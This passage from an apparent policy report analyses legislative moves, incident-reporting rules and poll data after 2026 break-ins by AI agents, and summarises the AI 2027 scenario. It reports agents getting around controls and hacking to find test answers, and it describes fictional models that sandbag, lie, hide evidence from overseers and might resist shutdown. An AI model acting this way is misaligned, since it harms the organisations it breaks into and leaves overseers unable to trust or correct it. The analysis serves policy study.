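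Legislators' statements at the time help to separate these causes. According to LaCasse, people familiar with the negotiations between Klobuchar, Thune and the Texas Republican Ted Cruz said that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated their bill. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, also cited the resignation when he renewed his call for a mandatory "kill switch". By contrast, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal cited the break-ins. In a letter asking for a vote on their AI testing bill, they wrote that attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubt about what the agents could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Their bill was already a year old, as Kingdon's theory would predict.

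The timing also suggests that the warnings triggered the September rush. The burst of new caucuses, letters and negotiations that Solender describes came seven weeks after OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July, but within about a week of public warnings by Coxon and other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Congress is usually away for much of August, which explains part of the gap. Even so, if the attack alone had been enough, more of this activity should have started in late July.

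But the warnings were linked to the break-ins. Anthropic had already called for coordinated pacing on 31 August, in the post describing its response to the incidents, and Amodei repeated the call in an essay 12 days later. The break-ins also gave legislators a reason to believe people who said that developers might lose control of their systems, and the warnings plausibly made responding to the break-ins seem more urgent. If so, it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the credit, because either might have achieved much less without the other.

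OpenAI added a third kind of pressure on 9 September, when it asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules. The company had an interest in shaping any law that followed, and a single national standard would spare it from having to follow differing state rules. Still, an industry's request for regulation weakens one of the usual arguments against regulating it.

### After the November election

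The Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws and require more incident reporting. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, so the bill could lose its Republican co-author.

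The new majority is too small to legislate alone. The Democrats are four votes short of 60 in the Senate and lack the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a presidential veto. They also disagree among themselves about whether AI companies should need licences or face new liability. Lawyers writing in National Law Review expect hearings and demands for documents first, and think a comprehensive law may not pass unless there is a major AI incident.

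More than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. When an AI system malfunctions, the group intends to consult its contacts in industry and the intelligence services, work out the causes and advise Congress. That might lead to a well-informed response sooner. But the arrangement is informal, since the caucus would depend on what those contacts choose to tell it.

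Another scandal soon drew attention too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, and legislators pushed to use the annual defence bill to limit chip exports. That bill is one of the few that Congress passes every year, so members often attach other measures to it. On 4 December, AP reported that there was still no consensus on what a safety law should contain or whether it should override state laws, and Congress had not enacted one.

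### Who has to tell the government

OpenAI and Anthropic themselves announced the break-ins by their AI agents. If a company wants to keep an incident quiet, governments will learn of it only from a victim, a whistleblower or a legally required report. Existing and proposed reporting requirements differ in their deadlines, and even more in their definitions of an incident.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Legal force |
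|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | state emergency office | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | binding since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | state government | 72 hours | binding from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "without undue delay" | binding since August 2025 |
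| AI Incident Reporting Act | US Commerce Department | 7 days after discovery | none, a bill |
| House Democrats' request | Congress | 48 hours after detection | none, a request |

Of the American duties, only California's was in force in July, and it is doubtful whether it covered the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" mostly by its consequences. The theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a loss of control over a model counts if it leads to death or injury, but nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The definition also includes a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, if this substantially increases the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI's agents got around controls, but lawyers could dispute whether they deceived OpenAI and how much they increased that risk.

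The European duty has a different gap, because it applies to the most capable general-purpose models that companies place on the EU market, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model that led the attack. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident also focuses on severe harm, such as deaths or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code that accompanies the Act is more specific and gives companies five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach.

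Federal legislators have used broader definitions. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report models that try to evade human oversight, even if no one is hurt. The Commerce Department would then have 48 hours to inform Congress of the most serious cases (Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*). Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), two days before OpenAI's staff received an alert about such behaviour. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier developers to report misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, and other safety incidents. The companies may refuse for now, but those Democrats will have the power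 to issue subpoenas from January.

Whether and when OpenAI would have had to report that summer depends heavily on the definition. Under a rule like the House Democrats' request, it could have had to report to Congress in late May, about six weeks before its agents reached Hugging Face, and at the latest by 29 June, 12 days before they did. A warning then might have led somebody to ask why the tests were still running. Under SB 53, the staff who saw the alert on 27 June would first have had to recognise a serious increase in catastrophic risk. They had just decided that the evaluation need not stop, so they were very unlikely to have reported it.

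A short reporting deadline would have made little difference in Anthropic's case. Every fixed deadline in the table starts when the developer discovers the incident or has reason to suspect it, and Anthropic did not discover its break-ins until it reviewed old test records in late July. A 48-hour rule would have brought the news forward by a few days at most, whereas a routine review of those records might have brought it forward by months. A reporting duty can even discourage such reviews, because a company that doesn't look for incidents has none to report. The federal crash-reporting order for cars has less of this problem, because a collision usually leaves damage and witnesses. A reporting rule for AI agents probably also needs a rule that requires companies to search their own records or lets outsiders search them.

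Wider definitions may also cause an agency to overlook the one report that matters. Agents often try forbidden shortcuts during training, mostly without consequence, and the agency could receive thousands of reports about them. OpenAI's own staff misjudged the relevant alert in June, and a government office that knows less about the system could easily do the same.

Reports to officials may also stay out of the news. California exempts SB 53 reports from its public-records law. The exemption protects security details and may make companies more candid, but it means an agency could act on an incident that voters never hear about. Such an incident would not change public opinion or how important voters consider the issue.

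## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents: what the polls show

OpenAI's admission on 21 July brought the break-ins to public attention. Two months later, Reuters reported that the share of Americans who saw AI as harmful to society had reached its highest level of the year. The share had risen three percentage points since August, a change small enough to be chance, and the August figure itself came after the news broke.

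To learn whether an incident changed opinion, pollsters have to ask an identically worded question before and after it, and choose respondents the same way both times. Few of the polls that newspapers cited in autumn 2026 were done this way. The others are useful for showing what people thought at the time, but they can't show whether opinion changed.

### A rise of three points

Since March 2026, Ipsos polls for Reuters have asked Americans whether AI is having a positive or negative effect on society. In the four-day poll that ended on 20 September, 39 percent of 1,277 adults chose negative, up from 36 percent in August, and 11 percent chose positive, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

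Two random samples from a public that had not changed its mind would still differ by a point or two. The usual test compares the observed difference with its standard error:

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares who answered "negative" in the two waves, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of respondents. If the August wave also had 1,277 respondents, the standard error is √(0.36 × 0.64/1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61/1,277), or about 1.9 points. With no real change, one comparison in twenty would produce a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors, about 3.8 points. The observed rise was three points, and a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 12 percent of the time.

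The same arithmetic gives a plausible range for the true change, from a fall of about one point to a rise of about seven, so opinion may have shifted in those weeks. A jump like the ten-point rise in fear of self-driving cars after the Tempe crash is very unlikely.

The threshold of 3.8 points is also slightly too low. Pollsters count some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population, and this weighting makes results less precise. The *design effect* is the factor by which weighting increases the variance. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) gives a design effect of 1.11 for a Reuters poll in August 2025. If the 2026 waves had the same design effect, the threshold would rise by a factor of √1.11, to about 4.0 points.

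A larger August sample would lower the threshold. The Straits Times does not give the size of that sample, and Reuters/Ipsos polls vary considerably in size. The one behind The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) had 4,531 respondents. With that many people in August, the threshold before any design effect would be 3.0 points, exactly the reported rise. Whether the rise met the threshold would then depend on rounding, since published figures of 36 and 39 could reflect a difference of anywhere from two to four points. Even with a sample that large, the result would be borderline at best.

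September's figure was the highest since March, which is only weak evidence that opinion changed. If opinion never changed and Ipsos asked the question every month, the seventh wave would still have a one-in-seven chance of being the highest.

The dates are a bigger problem than the sample. OpenAI had already admitted its role by August, so the 36 percent could already include any effect of that news. A change between August and September fits the events of September better, such as Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Dario Amodei's essay, which both came shortly before the interviews. In the same poll, 69 percent said they had followed the news that big AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

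Isolating the effect of the break-ins would require a survey wave from June or early July. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports 35 percent negative and 10 percent positive answers to what appears to be the same question, but doesn't give the interview dates. If the interviews took place before July, the rise by September would be four points. That would be barely statistically significant with samples of 1,277, and it would still combine the effect of the break-ins with that of other events over the summer.

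Two other organisations have better baselines, because they polled people before the admission. Pew Research Center (2026) questioned 3,488 adults about AI from 22 to 28 June, two weeks before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* covers 1,320 people interviewed between mid-June and 19 July, two days before the admission. Of these, 39 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years, and 18 percent a positive one. The match with the Reuters figure for September is a coincidence, because Annenberg asked about the next decade and Reuters about the present. If either Pew or Annenberg repeats its questions, comparing the results would give much better evidence than the change from August to September.

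### Opinion was already turning

Bentley University and the polling firm Gallup ask American adults every year whether AI does more harm than good. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten said it did in 2026, up from 31 percent in 2025. This rise of roughly eight points is more than twice the one in the Reuters series, and it reversed two years of improvement. However, Semafor published the figures on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's admission, so most or all of the interviews probably took place before it. The rise is therefore weak evidence of how the break-ins affected opinion.

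Quinnipiac University's national polls found the same shift. Its April 2025 release, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), already described Americans as wary of AI's effect on daily life. By March 2026, a growing number saw AI doing more harm than good in daily life and education, even though more people were using it, according to *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Comparing autumn 2026 with autumn 2025 would therefore overstate the effect of the break-ins, because the decline began before them. Worry about jobs is a likelier cause of the earlier part of the decline. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, nearly eight in ten expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade. In June's Reuters/Ipsos poll, about half of adults feared AI could cost someone in their household a job, with Democrats (61 percent) more worried than Republicans (47 percent). Grok's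 images and the deaths of teenagers may also have contributed, but none of these surveys separates their effects.

### A high starting point

Americans were already cautious about AI in 2023, three years before the break-ins. In May of that year, 61 percent believed it could threaten civilisation, according to The Star's *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Two months later, the polling company YouGov questioned 1,001 voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank. Axios' *Exclusive poll* reports that 72 percent preferred to slow AI development and 8 percent to speed it up, and that 86 percent believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe.

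The institute favours a cautious approach, which might have influenced its choice of questions, but pollsters without that aim got similar answers. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports that 77 percent of respondents in the 2025 Axios Harris poll wanted businesses to get AI right even if that meant slower progress. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters in a Fox News poll favoured developing AI carefully over advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China.

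| Poll | Choice offered | Cautious answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, July 2023 | slow development down or speed it up | 72% | 8% |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | get AI right or advance rapidly | 77% | 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | careful or rapid development | about 80% | about 20% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | develop AI safely or stay ahead of other countries | 73% | 23% |
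| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | slowing down is good or bad | 55% | 13% |

The rows don't form a trend, because the questions differ. Support for slowing down fell from 72 to 55 percent after three years of worsening news, but the more likely explanation is the different questions and the fact that about a third of respondents in the last row took no side. The Fox News and Reuters questions about competition with other countries are the most similar, though they also differ in wording and sample. Still, the later poll shows no sign of a greater demand for caution, which would be odd if the break-ins had greatly increased it.

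The high baseline may explain why a dramatic incident changed so few answers. People who already believed that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe would see the break-ins as confirmation and give the same answer as before. A question with two options would not show whether they had become more certain. In August 2025, before any of the 2026 incidents, 68 percent already wanted the government to regulate AI for public safety, and 67 percent expected AI to have unpredictable consequences that people could not control. The people left to persuade were a minority, and probably included many who pay little attention to news about AI.

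The harm was also remote from most people's lives. Nobody died, and the victims were mainly organisations. After the Tempe crash, a driver could easily imagine meeting a self-driving car, but it is harder for people to see how a break-in at a platform for software developers affects them. This is a guess about motives, though, and the Reuters series does not show whether people dismissed the news or never saw it.

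### The same public in different questions

Comparing polls by different organisations can give a misleading picture of how opinion changed over the summer. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71 percent of Americans said AI was moving too fast in a May 2026 YouGov poll for *The Economist*. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports a figure of 64 percent in an October survey by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. Treating these two figures as a trend would suggest that the break-ins reassured people.

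Another pair of polls, both by Ipsos, points the other way, but mostly, and perhaps entirely, because people with mixed feelings had to choose a side in the second poll. In September, 39 percent of respondents saw a negative effect on society, and half did not take a side. In October, in a poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, 57 percent said that AI was bad for society and 42 percent said that it was good.

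The ABC poll does contain one result that could be a trace of the break-ins. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* lists the shares of respondents who saw a high risk of various harms:

- 73 percent for AI hacking secure computer systems
- 65 percent for the loss of many jobs
- 62 percent for people losing the ability to make decisions without AI
- 54 percent for greater economic inequality
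- 33 percent for human extinction

In polling a few months after AI agents hacked several organisations, hacking ranked above jobs, which is usually the top worry. Majorities in both parties shared the concern about hacking. We would expect this if people had absorbed the news, but there is no earlier answer to the same question, so we can't tell whether the figure was just as high in the spring. Anthropic's April decision to withhold Mythos had already drawn attention to AI's skill at cyberattacks.

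The firm Public First surveyed adults in the United States and five other countries for Politico in September. The Romanian news site Digi24 reports that support for pausing further AI development ranged from 45 percent in Germany to 51 percent in the United Kingdom, with the United States, Canada, France and Spain in between. In each country, 30 to 40 percent wanted development to continue. On these figures, support for a pause was mostly a plurality, though Digi24 calls it a majority. More than half of respondents in every country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

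Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, dismissed the result as a typical technology panic, in which people have felt few harms but fear many. He noted that in every country except Spain at least a third of respondents seldom or never used AI, and he expects fear to fade with experience. American polling fits this prediction poorly. According to a summary from the magazine Futurism, reproduced in the blog post *Polls* (2026), chatbot use rose from 33 percent of adults in 2024 to 49 percent in a 2026 Pew survey, but only 16 percent expected AI to be good for society and 40 percent expected it to be bad. Robotaxi riders do seem to grow more comfortable with robotaxis, but chatbot users may like the product and still fear what the industry is building. The ABC poll is consistent with this, since more people called AI good for themselves (50 percent) than good for society.

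### How much AI weighed in the midterm vote

All these questions measure attitudes. To measure salience, a poll has to ask about AI alongside other issues, as AP-NORC did in October when it gave registered voters a list of possible priorities for the next Congress. About four in ten called new laws on AI a high priority, compared with eight in ten for lowering the cost of living and seven in ten for ending the war with Iran (National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*). About as many gave high priority to investigating the Trump administration as to AI laws.

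Other pollsters found much the same order at the top. The economy ranked first in Pew's survey, which Hartig (2026) summarises in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, names the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as the leading issues in Gallup's survey. UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections* reports that 50 percent of voters called the economy extremely important, 50 percent said the same of healthcare, and 47 percent of the Iran war. A large majority of voters can want AI developed safely even if most of them vote based on prices.

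The exit polls on 3 November seem to contradict this. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 percent of voters in NBC News's exit poll called data centres (the large buildings full of computers that run AI) "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. Together that is 56 percent, well above the four in ten who had wanted AI laws to be a priority a few weeks earlier.

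Much of the gap probably comes from how the question was asked. Voters who rate issues one at a time can call several of them major, and many had just seen months of advertisements about data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, but not the most crucial one. It is unclear how much of NBC's figure reflects views on AI itself. Nazzaro and Frazin describe the question as one about data centres, but Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* attributes the same 56 percent to "AI and data centers". Someone who dislikes a building site near her home and someone who fears rogue agents could both have said yes to the second version.

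### Why people oppose data centres

Opposition to data centres began before the break-ins. Seven in ten Americans told Gallup in May that they opposed an AI data centre in their own community (Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026)). The share was 65 percent in an academic survey in August and 76 percent among voters in NBC's exit poll. The samples and questions differ, but the figures show no sign of a jump in July. Democrats had settled on the issue about a year before the election, according to Nazzaro and Frazin. In August 2025, 61 percent of adults were already worried about the electricity that AI needs (The Daily Star's *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows*).

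Opposition to data centers extends beyond electricity bills and noise, the reasons commentators often give. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, written by the people who ran the August survey, describes how 1,000 adults explained their views in their own words. Damage to the environment, including water use, came first with 28 percent. Quality of life, which covers noise, followed with 15 percent. Distrust of AI and its industry accounted for 13 percent, and utility costs for 10 percent.

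That last figure may be too low, because people asked for a reason tend to give the one that sounds most concrete, such as a drained reservoir, rather than unease about a technology. CBS found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns on AI risks, sees data centres as a symbol of people's fear of losing their jobs to AI. So the vote probably expressed some hostility to AI in general, but it is much weaker evidence of a reaction to the break-ins, which had little to do with where data centres are built.

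The ballot measures support the same reading. Free Press Journal reports 41 local measures to restrict data centres in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio, and voters sided against the industry in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Another tracker had counted 33 restrictive measures as passed or leading by late on election night, with about a dozen still open. Both counts are lopsided, but opponents had already organised in these places, so the results are weak evidence of national opinion. The measures banned or paused construction, limited energy use, or gave voters a say over new projects, but did not require AI companies to test their agents more safely.

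It is harder to judge whether data centres decided the congressional elections. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had strict positions on data centres in their platforms. In the August survey, 48 percent of people who opposed local data centres planned to vote for a Democrat for the House, and 25 percent for a Republican. The link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. Even so, some voters may have chosen a Democrat because of prices and then adopted the candidate's view of data centres.

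Newsweek's evidence is weaker. It had rated every member of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans (87 percent) who had lost by the time it published were boosters. That means little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats, because if that share was also close to 87 percent, enthusiasm for AI made no difference.

The election can still change what comes of the break-ins, because many of the winning party's candidates had promised to be tougher on the industry. A dispute over land, water and power bills may therefore have helped create the political climate that Kingdon's theory requires. If a new law passed the following year, an observer who knew only about the law and the July incident could easily conclude that public alarm over the incident led to the law, even though the polls show hardly any change in alarm.

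### What an experiment would need

None of the results above comes from a randomised experiment, the most direct way to separate the effect of an incident from that of other news. In such an experiment, researchers would randomly assign respondents to read either a short account of an AI break-in or an unrelated text of the same length, then ask both groups the same questions. Because the assignment was random, a difference between the groups beyond sampling error would be an effect of the text.

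Such a study would need about 4,100 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift from 36 to 39 percent at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. That is more than three times the size of the September Reuters/Ipsos sample. A study with a few hundred people in each group could reliably detect only large shifts, so a null result would be almost no evidence against a shift of three points.

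Timing would also be a problem, because by the autumn of 2026 many people in the comparison group would already have heard about the Hugging Face incident, which would shrink the difference between the groups. Using a less famous case, such as the agent that opened Medicare files in Australia, would partly avoid this. Researchers would also need to question the same people again weeks later, because a short-lived effect cannot influence a vote in Congress. They would need to ask people to rank AI against other issues as well as to judge it. Even then, the experiment might overstate the effect, since participants have to finish a story that many of them would otherwise have skipped.

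## AI 2027 and other written scenarios

Pollsters could not separate the effect of the 2026 break-ins from that of other news in the same months. Someone writing a scenario doesn't have this problem, because they decide which event happens, how people react and how long each reaction takes. For the same reason, a story in which a disaster leads to a law is not evidence that disasters lead to laws. But if the story is detailed, readers can see who would have to act at each step and compare those steps with real cases.

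The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, released in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, as they approach *superintelligence*, AI that is much better than the best human at every intellectual task. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

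*AI 2027* was meant as a prediction, not as advice. The team wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They also drew on comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play the parts of governments and companies. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives readers specific hypotheses to examine, even if each is unlikely. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year for such AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

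This way of writing tends to leave out shocks. In a reply to critics, the AI Futures Project gives the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30 percent chance of happening. None of them is likely enough to enter the story. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.3)³ = 0.657

or about two in three. So a story made of the likeliest next events will usually be calmer than its own authors expect the world to be. The same goes for AI accidents. Any particular fatal accident is improbable, and a reader who finds none in the story shouldn't conclude that the authors expect none.

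### What the public knows at each date

OpenBrain names its models Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on. For most of the story, the public sees only older or weaker versions of what the company uses internally.

| Date | Inside OpenBrain | What the public sees | Public reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | work on faster AI research | Agent-1-mini, a cheap model | 10,000 people protest in Washington |
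| January 2027 | Agent-2, possibly able to survive and copy itself if it escaped | no release | |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, better than the best human programmers | no release | |
| July 2027 | Agent-3 does most of the research | Agent-3-mini | OpenBrain's net approval is −35 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research; staff suspect sabotage | no release | |
| October 2027 | dispute over switching Agent-4 off | a leaked memo about Agent-4 | 20% name AI as the country's most important problem |

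Net approval is the share who approve minus the share who disapprove, here 25 minus 60, or −35. By August it is falling towards −40. It was already low at the start, since AI 2027 puts OpenAI's real rating at −24 in spring 2025.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain cites the danger of its models as a reason not to tell people about them. Kokotajlo and Lifland specify in a note who knows what Agent-2 can do: 200 OpenBrain researchers, of whom 10 work on alignment (making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend), and 50 government officials, with several spies among the project's members. In May the company sidelines or fires some employees who sympathise with AI safety, because it fears they might talk. It had promised to share models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only releases outside the company as deployment, so the British government learns nothing. In reality,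 the EU's reporting duty has a similar gap for unreleased models.

In AI 2027, the public sees products and lost jobs, and the government responds to those. In August 2027, the White House knows that AI is deeply unpopular. It offers job training and unemployment insurance, points to the booming stock market and concentrates on beating China. This is a plausible account of how a backlash can miss the danger, because a politician can satisfy some voters who complain about jobs without asking whether the company can control its models.

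Two other events before October could have led to safety measures but did not. In February, China steals Agent-2. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, so the theft intensifies the race. In July, an outside evaluator finds that Agent-3-mini, after some further training, is alarmingly good at helping amateurs design a biological weapon. Outside evaluators have had the model for only a week when OpenBrain releases it. Rival companies ask for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but the president sides with OpenBrain.

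### The leak

In September, Agent-3, which OpenBrain uses to test Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some alignment tasks. That would make sense if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to do those tasks badly. Other tests suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover more often than its work requires. The results aren't proof, but when the human safety team learns of them, it writes a memo asking the company to stop using Agent-4 until it knows more. Others point out that DeepCent is only two months behind.

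A whistleblower gives the memo to *The New York Times* in October. Congress subpoenas OpenBrain and administration officials, and European leaders call for a pause. The government then creates an Oversight Committee in which officials and company leaders jointly manage OpenBrain. The government is responding to worries that the AI is out of control, that one private company has too much power, and that people are losing their jobs.

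The memo is a warning shot in which nobody dies. The public reacts about a month after the discovery, and the committee follows within weeks of the leak. That is fast, but not absurdly so, because the government already has a contract with OpenBrain and only needs to amend it. Similarly, California's DMV could suspend Cruise under existing rules.

The public first heard about the real break-ins of 2026 from a victim, Hugging Face. *AI 2027* treats an escape as possible but unlikely, because a scheming AI would expect humans to notice eventually and would do better to stay where it was. That reasoning applies to a patient and calculating system, but the agents that entered Hugging Face were looking for answers to a test and left thousands of traces. If less capable systems misbehave clumsily before more capable ones learn to hide their misbehavior, the public may get warnings earlier than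 in *AI 2027*.

### One vote, two endings

AI 2027 splits into two endings when the Oversight Committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending.

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company. Agent-5 understands what evidence would alarm the committee and prevents it from appearing. The public mostly favours negotiating a slowdown with China, but OpenBrain's leaders persuade the president to continue.

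In the race ending of AI 2027, people are joking by 2028 about AI safety researchers, who keep predicting disasters that don't happen. Trust grows with each week that passes without a visible incident, and officials hand over more control, until in mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. This is a reinforcing loop in which fewer visible failures lead to more trust, more trust gives the AI more control, and more control lets it hide more failures. Anyone who estimated the danger from the number of reported incidents would see it falling throughout. In the formula for reported incidents, the share of incidents that get reported has dropped to zero.

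In the slowdown ending, the committee votes the other way because of public pressure and its own fears. OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate. It then brings in several dozen outside researchers, who ask isolated copies the same questions and catch them in contradictory lies. This convinces the company to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in readable English, so researchers can check what it is planning, but it speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

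OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent because it has slowed down. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry in an emergency, to give OpenBrain most of the computing power of five rival American companies. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent, and it slowly pulls ahead again.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and humans go extinct. In the slowdown ending, it arrives about four months later, in April 2028, and humans stay in control. This is the scenario's clearest case of safer development that is barely slower. It depends on the generous assumption that a few months with readable models and more researchers are enough to solve alignment. The authors have said that they wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, and that a good ending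 was harder to write from the same starting point.

Congress plays almost no part in this rescue beyond investigating and passing payments for displaced workers. The public does not calm down afterwards, and in March 2028 most people want AI development to stop, although OpenBrain's net approval has recovered to about −20. The scenario gives no reason for the recovery. Voters may dislike the company a little less now that the government supervises it, but still want stricter limits.

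The public is equally angry before both votes in AI 2027, so we can't use the story to judge how much anger is enough to cause a slowdown. Either ending would become the other if two committee members changed their minds. Readers can cite the slowdown ending to argue that warning shots work, or the race ending to argue that they don't.

The commenter Wei Dai raised a different problem with the slowdown ending. Agent-4 lets humans lock its memory, even though it runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and could read messages about its own detection. Kokotajlo replied that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at company politics, or that the committee might decide without its knowledge. In January 2026 he conceded that Agent-4's surrender was a flaw and that it would probably find some way to resist. If so, even a strong reaction in October may come too late, and an earlier, smaller incident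 would have been more useful.

### Four percent

The scenario contains numbers that readers can compare with later polls, including one for Gallup's long-running question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Gallup (2026) notes in its July results that the question is open-ended. Respondents therefore have to think of AI without help from a list, which makes the question a demanding measure of salience.

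Philip, the host of the YouTube channel AI Explained, thought that *AI 2027* underestimated how angry the public would be about AI systems that can hack on their own. The authors stood by their forecast that only 4 percent of people would name AI in response to Gallup's question in 2027. They expected the most frightening capabilities to stay secret, and noted that few people name any one problem in the poll, even one that worries many. Climate change had drawn 1 percent the month before, and they doubted that a hacking AI would worry people more than four times as much.

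Other critics thought AI 2027 overestimated concern about AI. Max Harms predicted that people would not take AI seriously even after seeing very advanced models, and that AI companies would be more popular than in the story.

The forecast of 4 percent sits oddly beside the 20 percent in the scenario's own October. The two agree only if 4 percent describes the months before the leak. Suppose AI stood at 4 percent from January to September 2027 and at 20 percent from October to December. The average for the year would be

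(9 × 4 + 3 × 20) / 12 = 8 percent

so even a world that followed the story exactly would miss the forecast if someone judged it by the yearly average. The month matters as much as the number.

In December 2025, 1 percent of respondents gave answers in the computers and technology category, which includes AI. With samples of 1,000 people, a rise from 1 to 4 percent would be more than four standard errors, so Gallup would almost certainly detect it. A rise from 1 to 2 percent might be due to chance.

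Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from many people, expected a larger increase than that. With 96 forecasters, Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* put the share for January 2028 at 11.7 percent. The reasons listed with that estimate for expecting a low number were that the public cares about the economy, immigration and government, and that even inflation was getting only 9 percent. Once 136 people had taken part, the estimate was 19.3 percent. Both estimates are well above 4 percent, but they are for January 2028, which comes after the leak in the scenario, when the scenario would have AI near 20 percent.

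The AI Futures Project has reviewed the scenario's predictions once, in February 2026, but that review covered 2025 and could not settle a forecast about 2027. Until Gallup asks its question in 2027, the best available test is whether the two reasons behind that forecast have held up. The assumption of secrecy has held up poorly, since the public learned of Mythos's hacking ability in April 2026 and of the break-ins in July. The claim that salience is hard to move has held up better, since voters that autumn still ranked AI far below the cost of living.

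If that pattern continues, the 4 percent figure could turn out roughly right, but for only half of the reasons AI 2027 gives. The October chapter would also become less believable. In that chapter, a leaked memo raises the share to 20 percent within a month, with no deaths and a modest rise in unemployment. The real disclosures of 2026 involved victims but hardly moved the polls. The fictional memo describes a more alarming system, and by then AI has taken over a quarter of the remote work that existed in 2024. A stronger reaction is therefore reasonable, but a jump that large needs more explanation than AI 2027 gives.

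### Four deaths in intensive care

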